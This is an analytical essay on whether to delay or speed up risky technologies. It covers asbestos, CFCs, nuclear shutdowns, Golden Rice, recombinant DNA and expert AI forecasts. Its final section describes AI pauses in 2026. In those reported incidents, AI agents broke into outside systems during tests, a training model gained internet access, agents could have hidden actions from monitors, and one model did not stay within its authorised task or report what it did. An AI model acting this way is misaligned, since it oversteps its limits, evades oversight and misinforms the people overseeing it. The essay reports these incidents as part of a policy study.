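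Feedback outside the laboratory is also slower and often one-sided. The investors improved because they could see both what they lost by acting early and what they lost by waiting. Officials who approve a harmful technology will usually learn of the harm, while those who hold back a beneficial one may never learn what it would have done. If officials learn as the students did, experience will make them more cautious even when they are already too cautious. A firm that watches its rivals profit from a product it postponed will tend to become less cautious.

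## What earlier technologies show about haste and delay

Some decisions about new technologies are old enough for historians to judge. Comparing them requires looking at what people knew at the time, what they could have undone, and what they learned and lost by waiting.

### Warnings that went unheeded

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) examines whether warnings about 14 hazards could have led to earlier action. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the dust was injuring workers. Britain first limited dust in asbestos factories in 1931 and did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999.

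Deane knew only that asbestos dust damaged lungs. People learned that it also caused cancer by using it. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in factory workers, and in 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in people who had only lived near the mines. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure, so people kept dying of it long after the bans. Gans's case for learning by doing assumes that society discovers any harm soon enough to stop, which did not happen with asbestos. By one Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and 19 billion euros in building and compensation costs.

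Governments acted much faster on CFCs, which manufacturers had used since the 1930s as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants. The agency dates the first clear warning to 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays four years later, when the evidence of danger still came largely from calculations. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

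The delay over CFCs did less harm than the delay over asbestos because researchers worked out how CFCs would damage the ozone layer before most of the damage had occurred, and because manufacturers could find substitutes. The damage is also reversible, though slowly. In 2022 a United Nations scientific panel expected the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

These histories make early action look easier than it was. According to the agency's closing chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, the editors asked each author for the date of the first credible warning. An author who already knows that asbestos kills can pick out Deane's report, but an official in 1898 would have had to distinguish it from warnings that later proved wrong. To judge whether officials should have acted, we also need to know how often such warnings are false.

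### How often alarms are false

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. He took the cases from a list of public controversies that the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. Lawless chose them before much of the science was settled, so hindsight influenced the selection less than it did in *Late lessons*.

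If a new warning were as reliable as those on Lawless's list, the chance of harm would be 58 per cent. That would be enough to stop adoption in the running example, where adoption stops being worthwhile at one third. But Lawless listed prominent controversies, and an ordinary warning may be less reliable. Mazur found that valid warnings came more often from normal research at recognised scientific institutions than from government agents or campaigners, and that the effort sources and journalists put into publicity made no difference.

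Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), looked at regulations instead of warnings. Critics of the precautionary principle often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner searched for alleged examples and found 88, most of them in a few books by such critics. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Their list gives these totals:

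| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would add another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with failures to act, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review is good evidence that the critics' lists were unreliable, but much weaker evidence about how often precaution goes wrong, because it found 4 false alarms among 88 accusations, not among 88 regulations. Of the cases they considered settled, 28 were real risks and 4 were false alarms, or one false alarm in eight. If regulators had acted in all 32 unsettled cases and half of those risks proved absent, the share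 would rise to 20 in 64, or nearly a third.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticized an earlier version of the review for calling many very uncertain risks real. He said, for example, that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that the number of genuine false alarms would remain small.

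Two of the four false alarms were cases of haste. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to return and destroy much of the crop, but the disease did far less damage than the year before. In 1976 a new strain of influenza infected 12 soldiers at an army base in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the strain that caused the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population.

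The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The disease had affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. By mid-December officials knew of 107 cases and six deaths.

One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. This would have kept the option of vaccinating while delaying the irreversible step. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others rejected the idea because distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, doctors had used only about a quarter of the doses before the large outbreaks began. The objection was reasonable given the evidence available in 1976. Hansen and Tickner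 themselves doubt that mass vaccination was clearly the wrong choice.

Food irradiation is the only one of the four cases in which a technology was delayed for a long time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no new uses until the early 1980s. By then researchers had done more than 400 animal studies, but the FDA considered only five of them good enough to support safety on their own. People did learn by waiting, but they could have learned faster from fewer, better studies. One official estimate put the savings from irradiating a tenth of American poultry at up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think the delay did little harm, since better hygiene could also prevent food poisoning.

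### Closing nuclear power stations

Japan's experience with nuclear power shows that giving up a technology can also be dangerous. After the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel. Electricity prices rose, by more in some regions than in others. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, which increased deaths during very cold weather.

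Neidell and his co-authors estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which held 28 per cent of the population. They compared this with about 1,230 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 deaths from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the journal version, *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (2021), does not include that comparison.

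The comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake. The deaths from the accident had already happened or become unavoidable, so the shutdown could only prevent deaths from another accident. The evacuation, itself a precaution, caused most of the accident's deaths. The government might have prevented some of the cold-weather deaths by subsidising heating while the reactors were closed. Even so, the study shows that a delay can itself raise the background hazard while it lasts.

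Japan's shutdown was at least reversible. A new regulator issued stricter safety standards in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in August 2015. Germany chose permanent closure, although its government had extended the lives of its newest reactors shortly before the Fukushima accident. After the accident, it took eight older reactors offline for testing, and by the end of May 2011 it had decided to keep those eight closed and shut the other nine by 2022. According to the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), nobody carried out a cost-benefit assessment to support the decision.

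Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of closing ten reactors by 2017. They used hourly records to train an algorithm that predicted each power plant's output with and without the closures, then estimated the harm from air pollution around each plant. According to figures in Winters's *The Unintended Consequences*, the closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Coal and lignite replaced about 35 of these, and a fall in net exports made up for another 10.

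Toulouse School of Economics breaks down the yearly cost in the 2020 draft as follows:

- 8.7 billion dollars for about 1,100 deaths from air pollution, at 7.9 million dollars each.
- 1.8 billion dollars for 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 50 dollars a tonne.
- 1.6 billion dollars for more expensive electricity.

The total cost is about 12 billion dollars, while the benefit of fewer accidents and less waste was less than 200 million. The later version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the cost lower, at 3 to 8 billion euros a year.

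Winters's figures show the same renewable output with and without the closures, so they would exaggerate the cost if the closures encouraged Germany to build wind and solar power sooner. But emLab's *Out of phase*, a summary of the research, reports that coal and imports replaced most of the nuclear power even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

The risk of an accident is harder to estimate. Suppose a major accident would cost 300 billion euros. To be worth 3 billion euros a year, the closures would have to prevent a 1 per cent yearly chance of one. By 2011 the world had seen two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 15,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have a yearly chance of about 0.13 per cent, and the closures would be worthwhile only if an accident cost more than about 2.3 trillion euros. German reactors may have been safer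 or more dangerous than average, but the risk would have to be more than seven times this estimate to justify closing them if an accident cost 300 billion euros.

Germany's reactor closures had almost no option value. Closing the reactors showed little about how dangerous they had been, and because the closures were permanent, Germany could not have made much use of that knowledge anyway.

### Golden Rice

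Golden Rice is a genetically modified rice whose grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Its inventors announced it in 2000 as a way to prevent blindness and death in poor children who lack the vitamin. In "The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition" (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used option theory to study why India had not approved it.

Wesseler and Zilberman studied India's delay in approving Golden Rice. Their model applies McDonald and Siegel's waiting rule for investors to a government that weighs expected benefits against irreversible costs. From the fact that India had waited, they calculated that the costs must have seemed to be at least 199 million dollars a year for about a decade. They interpreted this figure as a measure of the opponents' political influence, and estimated that the delay had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy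 life in India.

The 199 million dollars is an inference about what officials believed, so it is not evidence that Golden Rice had such costs. It comes to about 1,400 dollars for each year of life lost. If Wesseler and Zilberman had valued a year of life more highly, officials would have needed to fear larger costs for the delay to make sense.

The estimate also assumes that India could have had the rice from the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that breeding problems, more than opposition, kept it from farmers. The first version contained at most 1.6 micrograms of beta-carotene and related compounds per gram, and a version with up to 37 appeared only in 2005. In early field trials in the Philippines, the rice then yielded less than farmers' usual varieties. If the rice was not ready, opponents did not cause all the loss. Supporters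 reply that regulation and vandalised field trials also slowed the breeding, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Golden Rice would have been easier to withdraw than asbestos, because rice mostly pollinates itself and farmers can go back to other seed. That strengthens the case for an early trial in a few districts, which could also have shown whether families would eat the rice. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farmers to grow in 2021, but a court withdrew the permits in 2024 because of doubts about its safety.

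### Two pauses meant for learning

Supporters of a moratorium on AI often cite a pause that biologists agreed among themselves. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance and those that would put animal virus genes into bacteria. The group had no evidence of harm, but bacteria that escaped and multiplied might be impossible to recall.

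The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with graded rules. Scientists could do low-risk experiments in ordinary laboratories. Riskier ones required sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded, and in 1979 it began to relax them substantially.

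Nobody learned much about the danger during the seven-month pause. It gave scientists time to agree on rules, and most of the evidence came from research they did under those rules. Volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of bacteria, and it did not settle in their intestines. In 1979 a team at the NIH reported that it had put the genes of a mouse virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory and given the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, or not infectious at all. Scientists were learning by doing, on a very small scale and with strong protection in case the fears were justified.

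The moratorium did little to hinder research because it was short and covered only some experiments, but the guidelines that followed hindered it more. In 1978 a Harvard team went to a British military laboratory to try to copy the human insulin gene because the work needed such tight containment. A rival group in California succeeded that year using synthetic DNA, which was not subject to the strictest rules. In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists had since done countless experiments with recombinant DNA without a reported incident. The original fear may therefore have been a false alarm, but the 1976 guidelines are not among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases.

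People learned much less from a later American pause, although it lasted more than five times as long. It concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. It ended in December 2017.

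The central question was how likely such work was to start a pandemic. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby put the chance at between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent for each year of work in one laboratory. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose experiments had helped start the controversy, replied that his laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is more than three million times higher than his estimate.

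The government commissioned a risk assessment of about a thousand pages, but the assessors found very little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories. The pause ended with a new procedure for reviewing proposals, but people still disagreed about the risk. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy.

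The two pauses differed mainly in what scientists could test. They could check whether altered bacteria infected mice without risking a disaster, but they couldn't measure the chance of a pandemic by waiting for laboratory accidents to cause one. Better records of minor accidents would have helped, and the government could have required laboratories to report such accidents during the 2014 pause. The 1974 moratorium also covered a small group of scientists around the world who largely accepted it, while the 2014 pause applied only to work that the US government funded, so scientists with other funding could continue.

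### What the record leaves out

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found a way to estimate how many inventions one industry had abandoned, even though nobody can list them. Their "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022) begins with Vitek, an American company whose jaw implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

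Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to the others, while patents for the materials themselves did not fall significantly. Fear of lawsuits had therefore reduced invention by firms that had nothing to do with the faulty product. The figure may overstate the loss if some inventors moved from implants to other devices, since that would lower the first count and raise the second. It is also impossible to tell from patent counts how many of the missing implants would have helped patients and how many would have injured them.

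Prevented disasters are just as hard to count. Starting in 1960, Frances Kelsey of the FDA delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only about 17 in the United States, where some doctors had handed out samples. People know what her caution achieved only because other countries allowed the drug. If every country had waited, thalidomide might now look like a useful medicine that regulators had held up for no good reason. When the whole world adopts or rejects a technology together, nobody can make that comparison.

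A technology's history can also look reassuring because luck prevented a disaster. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen considered what would have happened if manufacturers had used bromine instead of chlorine when they developed CFCs. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively. He reckoned that a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere, in every season, during the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it. Nobody was thinking about ozone when manufacturers chose chlorine, yet CFCs now appear in the record as a danger that people recognised in time.

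## What experts and the public expect, and what would change their minds

Most of AI's effects, unlike those of asbestos and CFCs, are still to come, so governments that want to influence its pace depend heavily on forecasts. In 2023, 22 well-informed people spent two months debating the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and their final estimates ranged from one in a million to 55 per cent. Each of them could give an estimate, but disagreement this wide is enough to make AI a case of deep uncertainty.

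### When experts expect advanced AI

A standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) regularly answers surveys about AI. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

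The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a median date of 2047.

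The date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance only by the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for expecting rapid progress, forecasts a narrower milestone. Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines than before. A company could reach this milestone long before AI outperformed professionals in every office job, so part of the apparent gap between the two groups' forecasts comes from their different definitions.

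AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its newest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026 but come from a 2024 survey. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the previous survey, from October 2023, and reports a combined forecast of a 50% chance that unaided machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047. That date is 13 years earlier than the one forecast in the 2022 survey.

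Averages hide wide differences within each group. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the most optimistic quarter of the institute's experts expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 50 per cent of American sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10 per cent.

### How fast people want AI to develop

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose a slower rate, 27 per cent the current one and 38 per cent a faster one. A government seeking expert guidance on pace would therefore find no clear answer.

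The American public leans more towards caution. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The choice was between safety and speed in general, and fewer people might have chosen safety if Gallup had mentioned medical treatments that would arrive later.

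Estimates of public opinion also depend on who answers. The Pew Research Center, in "How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence" (2025), found that 17 per cent of 5,410 American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a very similar question in 2026 and found 42 per cent. Many of its respondents had been especially engaged in earlier research, and weighting the sample to match the population would not remove that difference in engagement. The experts' answers were much closer, at 56 per cent for Pew and 57.5 per cent for the Forecasting Research Institute.

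### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

If people disagree because they lack information, waiting might bring them together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) by having two opposed groups look for the most informative questions that would be settled by 2030. One group had eleven people who were sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and the other had eleven who were concerned, including AI safety researchers. The study defined an "existential catastrophe" as human extinction, or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below a trillion dollars for a million years.

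The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's only from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously, not because of the debate.

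For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and what their forecast of the long-run risk would then be. The researchers calculated the forecast that a "no" would imply. The table gives the median answers for six questions. Because each median was taken separately, they do not average out exactly to each group's overall forecast.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it: concerned, sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes, if no | Sceptics' risk if yes, if no |
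|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1.0%, 0.02% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5%, 5% | 2%, 24% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
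| Developers try to disable a costly AI system that has sought power | 30%, 5% | 30%, 18% | 0.20%, 0.12% |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5%, 3% | 9%, 22% | 0.09%, 0.10% |

(Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.)

Rosenberg and colleagues measured the value of information by how much an answer should improve someone's forecast, rather than a decision. They expressed it as a percentage of the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The most valuable question for the concerned group was the one about safety researchers, at 2.4 per cent, and for the sceptics it was the one about superforecasters, at 1.2 per cent. Each group would therefore learn most from a change of mind among people it already trusts. Several popular topics, including faster American economic growth and compulsory testing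 of AI systems, had no value for the median member of either group.

### How little the best question would settle

The first question in the table did most to bring the two sides together. It refers to METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and to similar evaluators. In the pair of participants with the median result, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and the concerned participant put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. They would be about 30 points apart after a "yes" and about 19 after a "no". Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, on average, the answer should close about 5 per cent of the gap, or roughly one point.

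Even that narrowing depends on whose forecast one uses. The sceptic gave a 15 per cent chance of a "yes", which makes the expected gap about 20.9 points. The sceptic expects the concerned participant's estimate to fall towards their own. The concerned participant gave 31.5 per cent, which leaves the expected gap unchanged at 22.7 points. This follows from consistency, because a person who expected new evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

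The questions might have been poor ones. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for better ones by interviewing 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, about events that would change their forecasts. They turned the interviews into 75 questions, and eight forecasters, mostly superforecasters, estimated how much learning the answer to each would change their forecasts. In this study, the catastrophe was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000.

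Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The best of them was whether AI systems would do something like freezing the assets of at least 1 per cent of a country's people for over a year. It reached only 3.6 per cent of the maximum value, so the answer would leave nearly all of the uncertainty in place. A question for 2050, about AI causing large-scale deaths and an ineffectual response, reached 6.3 per cent. Several surprising answers together could move people a good deal further, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about this.

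### What a short delay could teach

Most of the questions run until 2030, and some will be hard to judge. The one about disabling a system that has sought power counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking, so the incidents behind the AI pauses of 2026 may already qualify, depending on what counts as disabling. If they do, then based on the table, both groups should become more worried and the gap between them should widen in percentage points. Another question was whether an AI would forecast better than a team of superforecasters in 2030, which had no value for the median sceptic. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the best language model on one leaderboard still trailed superforecasters in October 2025, with an average error score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081.

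A short wait is even less informative because of when the answers can arrive. Evaluators could report a "yes" to METR's question on any day, but a definite "no" can't come until the end of 2030. Only a "no" would narrow the gap between the middle pair, so a one-year pause would be too short to get that answer, although each month without a "yes" would be slight evidence for it.

Most of the answers also would not change what either group should do. In Jones's model, if AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year and the coefficient of risk aversion was 2, society should accept a one-off risk of up to 4.9 per cent. The median sceptic's estimate is below that limit after every answer in the table. The median concerned participant's estimate is above it after every answer except a theoretical solution to alignment, which would cut the estimate to 2 per cent.

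Such a solution would come from research, so the concerned group has a reason to want a delay in which people do safety work, even if the delay settles no arguments. The sceptics would see less benefit, because a solution would leave their median estimate at 0.10 per cent. The concerned group would more than halve its estimate if a pause were enforced, but that drop may not all be an effect of the pause itself. Most participants seem to have treated each event as evidence about the kind of world in which it happens, and a world whose governments can agree on a pause may be safer for other reasons too.

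The two groups may not need to agree on the risk to agree on a policy. Several sceptics found even their own low estimates worrying, and one wrote that the response to a 1 per cent chance of most people dying should be the same as to a 25 per cent chance. The groups also disagreed much less about the long run. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI will cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years.

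### How far to trust these numbers

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. AI Impacts found similar response rates across most of the groups it could compare, but people with strong views on AI may still have been more likely to answer. For the forecasting studies, organisers chose a few people because they disagreed with one another, so the results can help explain why opposing camps hold their views but not how common those views are.

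Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change researchers' forecasts. When AI Impacts asked researchers about machines doing every task better than humans, they gave an even chance by 2047. When it asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, they gave an even chance only by 2116. It also asked some respondents for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar permanent loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others, asked for the chance that this will happen because humans cannot control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, even though the second event is one way for the first to occur and so cannot be more likely.

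The Forecasting Research Institute also had trouble with wording. It asked its panel what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and initially reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because someone sure that progress will be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. After criticism, the institute corrected its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*.

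People may also be poor judges of what would change their minds. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates of the risk, but some then lowered their estimates because of political attention. The group also estimated what the risk would be if AI caused two escalating disasters. The median answer was 37 per cent when people spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour.

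Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political questions whose answers were known within two years, and nobody has a track record in forecasting human extinction. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would not settle who was right, because that outcome is only about 1.25 times as likely on the sceptics' final estimate as on the concerned group's.

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check, and experts have recently underestimated its progress. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that most biosecurity experts in one study did not expect AI to cross a critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

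In the spring of 2026, the institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

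These mistakes are a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the median forecast, and therefore less time to prepare. They are much weaker evidence about which camp is right about catastrophe. Both groups in the 2023 debate already thought AI would probably surpass humans at most economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

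Rapid progress has not changed general expectations much either. Over the nine months to spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact comparable to that of electricity.

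## What the AI pauses and pacing proposals of 2023 to 2026 show

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer agreed. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted or postponed parts of their own work five times, and both began to propose rules that would slow the whole industry. The pauses were short and partial, but they provide some of the only direct evidence of what AI developers learn and lose by waiting.

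### Whether 2023 was too early

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains why he thinks a pause made little sense in 2023: it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying them to prevent such behaviour to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do both, and he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger.

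This argument is good for alignment research but weaker for the other purposes a pause might have served. Governments could have spent 2023 working out how to verify that a rival had stopped training, which did not require a dangerous model. The argument also doesn't make clear when to stop, because next year's models will probably be even more informative.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is a reasonable response to the risk of pre-emption, but a promise that lapses whenever rivals are close gives them little reason to hold back.

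### The pauses of 2026

| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents attacked another company's systems during a test | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside cyber-security tests and some riskier training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training gained limited internet access | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days |
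| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | In tests the model did not reliably stay within its authority | Public release | Never released; successor about seven weeks later |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists similar break-ins by models from Google and Meta, so the problem was not limited to the two companies that paused.

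OpenAI's September pause is the most informative because it followed a failed fix. After the July attack, OpenAI cut back the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for tasks such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* (2026). It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, and on 20 September another model got online. When OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its training environments, they found weaknesses in almost every service it had left connected.

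ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI repaired the faults, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. The company learned something useful in 11 days by using advanced AI systems to attack its own defences. Like the biologists after Asilomar, it learned most from contained experiments and little from the passage of time.

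The pause improved OpenAI's containment, but there is no sign that it made the models better behaved. The company decided to keep training without any internet access, citing the current state of alignment research as one reason. Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified this.

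OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but did not interrupt its research. It said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "High" for AI self-improvement and "Critical" for cyber-security, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Shelving the earlier model made customers wait a few more weeks, but the company still released a very capable successor before the end of the year.

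Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Amodei said Anthropic had moved this stage from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Eleven days before the announcement, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic had raised 81 billion dollars in its stock market debut, so it could afford to wait.

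Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and be about to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. Both could be right about the incentives, which is why several of the proposals that followed rely on outside inspectors.

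All but the last of these pauses were reactions to something that had already gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had proposed something similar: a developer whose model fails a set of safety tests pauses related work and notifies the others, who pause as well. All of them resume only after taking adequate precautions. In September 2026 OpenAI paused alone, without knowing whether other laboratories were following comparable standards.

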